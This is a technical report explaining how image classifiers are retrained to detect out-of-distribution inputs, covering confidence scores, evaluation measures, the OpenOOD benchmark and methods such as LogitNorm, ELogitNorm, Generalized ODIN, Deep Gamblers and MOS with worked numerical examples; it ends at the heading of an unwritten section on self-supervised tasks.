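# Retraining image classifiers to recognise out-of-distribution inputs: training losses, gains and costs

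## Detecting unfamiliar images: the problem, the scores and the measures

An image classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It gives every new picture one of the labels on the list, along with a number between 0 and 1 that people usually read as its confidence. No list covers everything a camera might capture. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier ought to reject them, but an ordinary one labels each selfie as a dish.

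Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying images that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. Such images are called *out-of-distribution* (OOD), while an image from the same source and the same classes as the training images is *in-distribution* (ID). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) credits the name to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The task matters most where a wrong label does harm. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a diagnostic system that cannot reject an unfamiliar disease will report a familiar one. High confidence makes such an error worse. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and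 Trappenberg, 2026) observes that a wrong answer given with 95% confidence may go unquestioned, whereas a visibly uncertain one lets a person step in.

Classifiers can be very confident about unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its confidence averaged 95% on new photographs from those classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, but not by much, and confidence enhancement methods retrain the network to widen that gap.

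### From pixels to probabilities

A network computes its answer in stages. Successive layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called *features*, which come out of the last layer but one. The ResNet-18 (a common small network) that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, trained has 512 of them. The final layer combines the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the *logits*, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an image $x$ and $K$ classes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

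$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, with logits 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding. The exponential grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 10, 7 and 6 give exactly the same probabilities.

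Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss. The standard loss for classification is *cross-entropy*, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the $N$ training images:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where $y_n$ is the correct class of image $x_n$. In the example the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 3.07 if the second is.

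### What the loss leaves open

Every term in that average belongs to an ID image. Suppose two networks give the same outputs on all the training images, but on pictures of house numbers one puts all its probability on "truck" and the other spreads it evenly over the classes. Their losses are identical, so cross-entropy does not favour either network. Softmax also cannot express "none of these", because the $K$ probabilities sum to 1 for any image. The least confident output a ten-class network can give is 10% for each class, and the loss does not reward that output on an unfamiliar image. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, attribute the problem to the fact that training teaches the network to map ID images to labels but does not teach it to withhold one.

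How a classifier responds to an unfamiliar image depends partly on which features were useful for separating its training classes. Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a hypothetical network that recognises dogs by their heads and ignores their bodies. The head is enough to tell dogs from the other classes, but the network may also confidently label an object "dog" because it faintly resembles a dog's head, even if the rest of it looks nothing like a dog.

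The architecture also plays a part. Hein and colleagues proved that if almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. ReLU units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually stays inside a single region. There each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in that region.

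This result does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values have an upper limit and a photograph can't be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this, but they also tested images within that limit. They scaled random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then projected the result back into the permitted range of pixel values. The classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these images. The images are contrived, and the averages on house numbers are a better guide to everyday use, but the experiment shows that keeping pixel values valid does not by itself prevent high confidence. Not all classifiers behave this way. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for inputs far from the training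 data.

### A score, a threshold and a detector

Besides the classifier, a detector needs a score $S(x)$ that tends to be higher for familiar images and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts an image $x$ and keeps the classifier's label if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, and otherwise rejects the image. Developers can set the threshold without any OOD images, typically at the value that accepts 95% of a set of ID images.

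The oldest of the three scores that matter below is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline despite the 91% on noise. They reasoned that a probability can be badly wrong as a measure of confidence and still rank images usefully. If ID images mostly score 0.99 and OOD images mostly score 0.85, a threshold between those values separates the two groups well, even though 0.85 is far too high for an OOD image.

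Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the MSP with a quantity computed from the logits before softmax:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

The *energy*, a term from physics, is minus this quantity, so familiar images should have low energy and a high score. (The general formula includes a temperature, here set to 1.) The score behaves like a smoothed version of the largest logit. For logits 5, 2 and 1 it is 5.07, and for 10, 7 and 6 it is 10.07, while the MSP is 0.94 both times. The energy score therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

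They also argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that a low score marks a rare kind of image. A weakness of this argument is that ordinary training does not fix the level of the energy, because adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy but not its cross-entropy. Whether the score tracks familiarity in a given network therefore needs to be tested.

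The *nearest-neighbour score* ignores the logits and works on the features. Sun and colleagues take the feature vector $\phi(x)$, divide it by its length to get $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2$, and do the same for every training image. They then sort the stored training vectors by their distance from $z$ and use the $k$-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

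Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a closer, more familiar image. They chose $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. An older approach fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class and measures the distance to its centre. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume this shape, which is an advantage because the features in their networks failed a statistical test for a Gaussian distribution. However, it requires storing feature vectors and searching through them for each new image.

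All three scores are computed without changing the network. They can be used on an ordinary classifier or on one trained with a different loss, so the score and the training method can be chosen separately, and a published gain may come from either.

### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a detector when OOD images are rare, because a detector that accepts every image is still right most of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the chance that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

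For example, suppose four ID images have confidences 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD images have 0.97, 0.70 and 0.40. That makes twelve pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image at 0.99 has a higher confidence than all three OOD images, those at 0.95 and 0.90 are each higher than two, and the one at 0.60 is higher than one. The ID image has the higher confidence in eight of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is about 67%.

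The AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a working system uses one. *FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only four ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the three OOD images, those at 0.97 and 0.70, are then accepted, so FPR95 is 67%, the same as the AUROC by coincidence. Without the ID image at 0.60, the threshold rises to 0.90 and FPR95 halves to 33%, while the AUROC rises only from 67% to 78%. A few odd-looking ID images can thus determine FPR95, and two detectors may rank differently on the two measures.

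Papers differ on which images they call "positives". Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use the term for ID images, and the definition above follows them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for OOD images, so its version of the measure is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the small example, catching all three OOD images means rejecting everything up to 0.97, including three of the four ID images, so the result is 75% instead of 67%. Figures under the two conventions are not comparable. The AUROC is the same under both, because reversing both the sign of the score and the roles of the groups leaves every pair in the same order.

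*ID accuracy* is the share of ID test images that the classifier labels correctly, which neither measure reflects. Yang and colleagues' definition of the task says that detection should not harm ID accuracy, a condition relevant to any method that alters the network.

### Post-hoc methods and confidence enhancement

A *post-hoc method* changes only how images are scored and leaves the trained weights as they are. Zhao and Cao contrast this with *confidence enhancement*, which they define as retraining or fine-tuning a network with prior knowledge about OOD images to make it more sensitive to them. Zhao and colleagues describe the same kind of method as one that modifies the loss function or the learning process. The second description is more useful because some of these methods change the loss without assuming much about what OOD images look like.

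The case for retraining is that a post-hoc score can use only what the network has already learned. If the dog classifier ignores bodies, its outputs may contain little information about them. Zhao and Cao also give the case against retraining, which is that prior knowledge about OOD images is a guess about inputs nobody has seen, and a wrong guess can mislead the network. Yang and colleagues add that retraining can cost too much for a system already in production.

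Researchers disagree about whether confidence enhancement includes *outlier exposure*, which trains the network on images from outside its classes as well as images from within them. Zhao and colleagues call it a special case of confidence enhancement, and *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) also places it there. Yang and colleagues list post-hoc detection, confidence enhancement and outlier exposure as three separate groups. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts outlier exposure among the training-based methods but discusses it separately. In this report, confidence enhancement includes outlier exposure, since both change the network's weights to improve detection. The distinction still matters because methods that need *auxiliary outliers* (real images from outside the ID classes) use information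 that the others lack. Some methods avoid that need by generating their own *synthetic outliers*.

Confidence enhancement either retrains a network from scratch or fine-tunes a finished classifier. Retraining from scratch starts with random weights and applies the changed loss throughout, while fine-tuning applies it for a short time, usually in smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their smaller networks from scratch for 100 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. For their largest dataset, they used weights released by a method's inventors where available, and otherwise fine-tuned a standard classifier for 30 epochs with a learning rate (the size of the steps) of 0.001 instead of 0.1. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for only 10 epochs. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, but features learned under the old loss may remain, so a poor result after fine-tuning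 does not mean the same loss would do poorly when training from scratch.

### The OpenOOD test sets

Papers on OOD detection long used different test images and tuning rules, which made their results hard to compare. OpenOOD is a shared benchmark meant to fix this. Version 1.5 uses each of four datasets in turn as ID and pairs it with several OOD datasets, grouped into *near-OOD* images, which closely resemble the training classes, and *far-OOD* images, which clearly differ from them.

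| ID dataset | Classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 other ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 other ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes |
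| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none |

The two CIFAR datasets have 50,000 training images each, 32 pixels square. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million larger photographs, and ImageNet-200 is a subset that takes less compute to train on.

Zhang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD test sets by content for CIFAR and by difficulty for ImageNet. The near-OOD sets for CIFAR show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far-OOD sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns and scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection, so a detector cannot tell them apart by picture quality and has to respond to what the pictures show. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that content gave no clear dividing line, so the team sorted the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. The finding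 that near-OOD images are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows from how the sets were sorted.

They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and left out two once-popular test sets in which visible artefacts revealed which images were OOD. Tuning uses a separate set of OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test sets. The auxiliary outliers also share no classes with the OOD test images. In the first version of OpenOOD they did share classes, so a network could train on the kinds of image it would later have to reject, which reduced the task to ordinary supervised classification. The team found it too hard to assemble outliers without such overlap for ImageNet-1K, the largest of the four datasets, so the benchmark does not test outlier exposure on it.

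## Changing how the classifier learns its confidence

The most direct form of confidence enhancement keeps the ordinary training images and changes how the loss uses the network's outputs. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, long after the network has learned to pick the right class. LogitNorm and its successor ELogitNorm remove this incentive to enlarge the logits. Older methods add an output that measures doubt, or an option to choose none of the classes.

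### Why cross-entropy rewards large logits

Suppose a network with three classes assigns the logits (4, 1, 0) to an image from the first class. The probability of that class is 0.936 and the loss is 0.066. Doubling the logits to (8, 2, 0) raises the probability to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003. The prediction is the same, because the first logit is still the largest, so the loss falls only because the network is more confident.

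The same holds for any correctly classified image. If a factor $s$ multiplies all the logits, the loss changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x)\bigr] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i f_i - f_y$$

where $p_i$ are the probabilities that softmax computes from the scaled logits. The sum is a weighted average of the logits, and an average of unequal numbers is smaller than the largest of them. When the correct class has the largest logit, the rate is therefore negative, and larger logits mean a smaller loss. In the example the rate is −0.21 at the original logits and −0.009 after doubling. The reward shrinks quickly but never disappears, since the loss reaches zero only for infinitely large logits.

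A misclassified image has the opposite effect. If the second class were the correct one, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. Such mistakes keep the logits small early in training, but a modern network eventually classifies almost all its training images correctly, and then little prevents the logits from growing.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked this growth in a network training on CIFAR-10 by measuring the *norm*, or length, of the logit vector, $\lVert f \rVert = \sqrt{f_1^2 + \dots + f_K^2}$. The average norm kept rising, both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for pictures of house numbers not used in training. In the trained network it was 12.80 for the photographs and 10.91 for the house numbers, so the network made very confident predictions for both.

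Recent classifiers show the same inflation. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from imitation, reports a CIFAR-10 network whose median top probability on familiar images exceeds 0.99999. The median gap between its largest and second-largest logits is 14.4. With two classes, a gap of 3 is enough to give a probability of 0.95.

### LogitNorm

Any logit vector is the product of its norm and a vector of length 1 that gives its direction. The direction alone determines which class comes first, while the confidence depends on the norm as well. LogitNorm, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, divides the logits by their norm times a constant $\tau$, the temperature, before it applies cross-entropy:

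$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}$$

The vectors (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have norms of about 4.12 and 8.25. Dividing each by its own norm gives (0.97, 0.24, 0) both times. With $\tau = 1$, the probability of the first class is 0.54 and the loss is 0.62 for both, so doubling the logits does not lower the loss. The network can lower it only by turning the vector further towards the correct class.

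The temperature sets how confident the network can be during training, because the scaled logits always have norm $1/\tau$. No scaled logit can lie above $1/\tau$ or below $-1/\tau$. The largest conceivable gap between the correct class and the rest is therefore $2/\tau$, and this gives a lower bound on the loss:

$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} \geq \log\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-2/\tau}\right)$$

For ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the bound is about 0.80. The true minimum is higher because a vector of norm $1/\tau$ cannot have all its entries at those extremes at once. The best arrangement makes all the wrong classes equal, with a gap of $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau$ between them and the correct class. In this example, the smallest possible loss is therefore 1.42, and the correct class's probability cannot exceed 24%. Even a perfect classifier would have a large loss on every image, and Wei and colleagues found that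 high temperatures made training difficult. For CIFAR-10 they used $\tau = 0.04$, which makes the minimum loss practically zero. Choosing this value took several training runs, which they compared on images of random noise.

At a temperature of 0.04 the scaled logits have norm 25, so the network can be as confident in training as an ordinary one. LogitNorm helps after training, when the detector computes the MSP from the unnormalised logits. The loss does not prescribe the norm of these logits, but in the trained network it averaged 1.48 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.49 for house numbers, a ratio of three, compared with less than 1.2 under cross-entropy. Logit vectors with a small norm give nearly equal probabilities. In one pair of images from Wei and colleagues, cross-entropy gave both a top probability of 1.0, while LogitNorm gave 0.66 to the ID image and 0.14 to the OOD image. Wei and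 colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why the loss improves detection.

Small logits alone do not produce the effect. The same team added a penalty on the logit norm to ordinary cross-entropy, and the norms fell to 1.90 for CIFAR-10 and 1.74 for house numbers. Because both groups shrank together, detection was worse than without the penalty, with the average FPR95 rising from 49.5% to 57.6%.

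The original 2022 experiments tested a WideResNet (a common convolutional network), trained for 200 epochs, on six OOD test sets of textures, house numbers and scenes. With the MSP as the score, LogitNorm cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 49.5% to 15.7% and raised the AUROC from 91.6% to 96.9%. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5% and the AUROC rose from 75.1% to 85.7%. The gains varied a lot between test sets. For the CIFAR-100 network, the FPR95 fell from 79% to 46% on house numbers, but only from 81% to 80% on Places365 scenes.

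The choice of score accounts for part of the improvement. An ordinary cross-entropy network with the energy score already had an average FPR95 of 26.8% on CIFAR-10, so the gain over the better of two simple baselines was about 11 points rather than 34. None of the six test sets was near-OOD as the OpenOOD benchmark defines it, so it was unclear how well LogitNorm would work on images that closely resemble the training classes.

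### Feature collapse and ELogitNorm

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of collapse that LogitNorm causes in the features from which the network computes its logits.

*Dimensional collapse* means that a network's features vary along only a few directions. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm and found that its features had close to zero variation along several independent directions. The network has 512 features but uses far fewer to tell images apart, so it may discard information that could have separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

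*Origin collapse* is the tendency of OOD images to cluster near the origin of feature space, where every feature is zero. Ding and colleagues trained a network with only two features, plotted them, and found that OOD images of house numbers clustered there even under ordinary cross-entropy. They argue that LogitNorm strengthens this tendency because the norm of the logits is roughly proportional to the norm of the features, which is the distance to the origin. Dividing by the norm of the logits is therefore much like dividing by that distance.

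Their remedy, ELogitNorm, replaces that distance with the average distance to the decision boundaries. The final layer computes each logit as $f_i = w_i^\top \phi + b_i$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector, $w_i$ a vector of weights and $b_i$ a constant. The boundary between the predicted class $c$ and another class $i$ is the flat surface on which $f_c = f_i$. A point's distance to this surface is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of $w_c - w_i$. Averaging over all the other classes gives

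$$D(\phi) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq c} \frac{|f_c - f_i|}{\lVert w_c - w_i \rVert}$$

and ELogitNorm applies cross-entropy to the logits divided by $D(\phi)$:

$$L_{\text{ELogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/D(\phi)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i/D(\phi)}}$$

If the logits are again (4, 1, 0) and every pair of weight vectors is 2 apart, the distances to the two boundaries are 1.5 and 2, so $D$ is 1.75. The scaled logits are about (2.29, 0.57, 0), and the first class gets a probability of 0.78. If the features double and the constants $b_i$ are zero, the logits and $D$ both double and the loss stays the same, as in LogitNorm. But moving the weight vectors apart lowers the loss. If they were 10 apart and the logits were unchanged, the first class would get a probability of 0.9998. The distance between the weight vectors thus acts as $1/\tau$, and it is learned in training, so nobody has to choose a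 temperature.

The theoretical case for this change is weaker than the experimental one. Ding and colleagues point out that $D$ is zero wherever all classes tie, which for 512 features and ten classes is a 503-dimensional set, whereas the norm of the features is zero only at one point. They conclude that ELogitNorm avoids collapse to that point. But LogitNorm divides by the norm of the logits, which is zero wherever all ten logits are, in general a 502-dimensional set. The contrast comes almost entirely from using the feature norm in place of the logit norm. The experimental support comes from detection results and from the measured features, which vary more evenly across directions under ELogitNorm.

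For those results the team used the OpenOOD test sets. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of the three smaller datasets and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K for 30 epochs. With the MSP as the score, the AUROCs in percent were:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD: cross-entropy | Near-OOD: LogitNorm | Near-OOD: ELogitNorm | Far-OOD: cross-entropy | Far-OOD: LogitNorm | Far-OOD: ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
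| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 92.33 | 92.89 | 90.73 | 96.74 | 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 78.47 | 79.68 | 77.76 | 81.53 | 84.51 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.66 | 83.06 | 90.13 | 93.04 | 93.58 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 74.62 | 76.88 | 85.23 | 91.54 | 93.19 |

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm both improve far-OOD detection on all four datasets, by 3 to 8 points. Near-OOD detection improves clearly only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm does slightly worse than cross-entropy but better than LogitNorm.

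For each of the three larger datasets, the near-OOD average combines two test sets, and ELogitNorm gains on the easier one and loses on the harder one. On ImageNet-1K, for example, the AUROC rises from 79.95% to 83.24% on NINCO but falls from 72.09% to 70.52% on SSB-hard. The far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 is also uneven, at 14 points on handwritten digits and 10 on house numbers, but only 1 on textures and 2 on scenes. A plausible explanation is that these losses help most with images that lack the features of the training classes, since such images produce short logit vectors. An animal outside the training classes can still produce a long vector if it shares most of its features with one of them.

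The improvement also depends on the score. With the nearest-neighbour score, ELogitNorm raises far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.8 with the MSP. On ImageNet-200, the gains with the nearest-neighbour score are 2.9 points for far-OOD images and 1.2 for near-OOD ones. The near-OOD results vary more across scores than Ding and colleagues suggest when they describe the gains as consistent. With SCALE, a post-hoc method that rescales the features, ELogitNorm lowers near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 84.8% to 80.8%. They do find that ELogitNorm works with more scores than LogitNorm and has better calibration and ID accuracy.

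Other recent methods also act on norms. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) fine-tunes a trained classifier to keep the norms of image background features below a set limit. The backgrounds stand in for OOD images, and the fine-tuning also lowers the feature norms of real OOD images. Unlike the failed penalty on all logits, this method does not constrain the main object's features. *BootOOD* (2025) moves the norm-based task to a separate part of the network, because imposing it on the classifier can reduce ID accuracy.

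### A separate output for confidence

LogitNorm still derives confidence from the class scores. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) describes an older method that computes confidence separately. It adds a small branch to the network that receives the same features as the final layer and outputs one number $c$ between 0 and 1. The training images have no labels for the correct value of $c$, so the loss has to be designed to make the branch output useful values.

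They compare their solution to an exam in which a student may buy hints at the cost of a few marks. A good strategy is to buy hints only for the questions one would probably get wrong, so the number of hints reveals how unsure the student is. In the network, the hint is a share of the correct answer. Training mixes the predicted probabilities $p_i$ with the correct label, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

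$$p_i' = c\,p_i + (1-c)\,y_i$$

The loss is the cross-entropy of the mixed probabilities plus a charge for low confidence:

$$L = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c$$

With $c = 1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. With $c$ near 0 the network receives almost the whole answer, but the penalty becomes very large. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the correct class has a probability of only 0.2, a hint with $c = 0.5$ lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.86. If the correct class has a probability of 0.95, the same hint raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value, $c = \lambda / \bigl((1+\lambda)(1-p_y)\bigr)$, or 1 if that is smaller. The branch therefore learns to estimate, from the features alone, how much probability the correct class will get. At test time there are no hints, and $c$ serves as the score.

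The scheme needed several changes before it worked. As training went on, $c$ tended towards 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor set a target for the confidence penalty and adjusted $\lambda$ after each step to keep the penalty near it. The network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning hard distinctions, which they corrected by giving hints for only half of the images. A large network can also learn its training images so well that it makes no mistakes on them, and so has nothing from which to learn low confidence. To keep some images difficult, they cropped and flipped them and masked random patches.

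With CIFAR-10 as ID and a mixture of scenes and other objects as OOD, the learned confidence beat the MSP of an ordinary network in all three architectures tested. FPR95 fell from 40.9% to 28.9% in a DenseNet, from 36.1% to 23.3% in a WideResNet and from 41.6% to 19.2% in a VGG13. These tests covered only datasets with ten classes. The method also assumes that the branch responds to an unfamiliar image as it would to a familiar one that the network would get wrong. The experiments partly support this assumption. A threshold chosen to separate correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones also worked acceptably for OOD images, though usually less well than a threshold chosen with OOD examples.

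Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, split the confidence in a different way. A softmax probability, they observe, takes for granted that the image is ID. By the rule of conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

For an unfamiliar image, both quantities on the right may be small, say 0.09 and 0.1, but their ratio is still 0.9. An ordinary classifier outputs only the ratio. Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a quotient, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$, and train the network with ordinary cross-entropy. The divisor $g$ is a single number between 0 and 1 that a small extra layer computes from the features. The numerator $h_i$ measures how well the features match class $i$. In the most robust version, it is the cosine similarity between the feature vector and the class's weight vector. The detector discards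 the quotient and uses either the largest $h_i$ or $g$ as its score.

Like LogitNorm, Generalized ODIN divides the logits by a number that differs from image to image, but here the network learns that number, $g$. Because every training image is ID, nothing forces $g$ to behave like the probability of being ID. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the quotient form only encourages the split they want. As in ODIN, an earlier post-hoc method, they also shift each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. ODIN needs OOD images to set the size of the shift, whereas Generalized ODIN uses only ID images.

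In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the two changes together raised the AUROC against house numbers from the MSP's 78.1% to 95.9%. Using the same network on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues later measured an average FPR95 of 25.2% for Generalized ODIN and 15.7% for LogitNorm.

Hsu and colleagues also tested the method on DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes as photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture. They trained on photographs of about half the classes and tested changes of class and style separately. On sketches of the training classes, the method's AUROC was 84.5%, compared with 75.5% for the MSP. On photographs of the other classes, which are OOD in content but match the training images in style, its AUROC was 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for the MSP. The method was therefore better than the MSP at detecting an unfamiliar style but worse at detecting an unfamiliar class. Much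 of its success on house numbers and scenes may come from differences in appearance, and a benchmark with only such test sets would not reveal this weakness.

### Letting the classifier choose none of the classes

An extra class would let softmax express "none of these", but the network then needs a reason to use it when every training image belongs to a listed class. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, took the reason from betting. A gambler can divide a stake among the horses in a race and keep part of it in reserve. Money on the winner pays out $o$ times the stake, and reserved money comes back unchanged. In the network, each class is a horse and an additional output $p_{\text{abstain}}$ is the reserve. The loss becomes

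$$L = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right)$$

Putting everything on the correct class gives a loss of zero. Abstaining entirely gives a loss of $\log o$, whatever the correct class is. With a payoff of $o = 2$ this is 0.69, which is better than the loss of 1.61 from a bet that gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. A higher payoff makes betting more attractive, and the useful range runs from 1 to the number of classes. Below that range the best strategy is always to abstain, and above it always to bet. Even within the range, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a payoff below 6.3 learned only to abstain unless they first trained for 100 epochs with cross-entropy.

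*Deep Gamblers* aimed at selective classification, in which a classifier declines the familiar images it is likely to get wrong. Its classifier had an error rate of 0.66% on the 80% of CIFAR-10 test images it was most certain about, compared with 1.05% when the images were selected using an ordinary network's MSP. The only evidence on OOD inputs comes from an artificial problem with two overlapping clouds of points for training and a third, distant cloud that appears only in testing. The abstention output rejected the third cloud sooner than a score based on how evenly the probabilities were spread. This shows that the idea can work in two dimensions, but is weak evidence that it works on photographs. The abstention output and the confidence branch are still used as points of comparison, including in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training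 Paradigm Shifts* (2025).

*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) gives the network real training examples for its "none of these" option without using outside images. When Huang and Li trained networks on more of ImageNet's classes, the average FPR95 of the MSP rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000. They therefore divided the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gave each group its own softmax with an extra category called "others".

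A photograph of a dog then provides eight lessons at once. In the animal group the correct answer is the breed, and in each of the other seven groups it is "others". The loss is the sum of the eight cross-entropies. An ID image should get a low probability of "others" in its own group, while an OOD image should get a high one everywhere. The score is therefore minus the lowest "others" probability among the $G$ groups:

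$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1 \leq g \leq G} \, p^{g}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

Huang and Li kept the features of a pretrained ImageNet network fixed and trained only the final layer. The average FPR95 over four test sets of plants, scenes and textures was 40.0%, compared with 77.0% for the MSP and 71.0% for the energy score. ID accuracy hardly changed, at 75.16% against 75.20%. However, another post-hoc method did better on textures.

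The choice of groups matters, but an expert need not define them. Grouping classes automatically by feature similarity still lowered FPR95 by 18 points relative to the MSP, and even random groups beat the MSP on three of the four test sets. Part of the gain therefore seems to come simply from training an "others" category. However, the animal group's "others" category is trained on plants and tools but never on animals outside the training classes, so the loss does not train the classifier to reject such animals. The four test sets, which contain plants, scenes and textures, did not test this case.

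Huang and Li also tried fine-tuning more than the network's final layer. ID accuracy improved, but detection sometimes got worse. They suspect that training more layers let the network fit its labels too closely and made it more confident about OOD images as well.

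## Self-supervised tasks: predicting rotations and matching augmented copies

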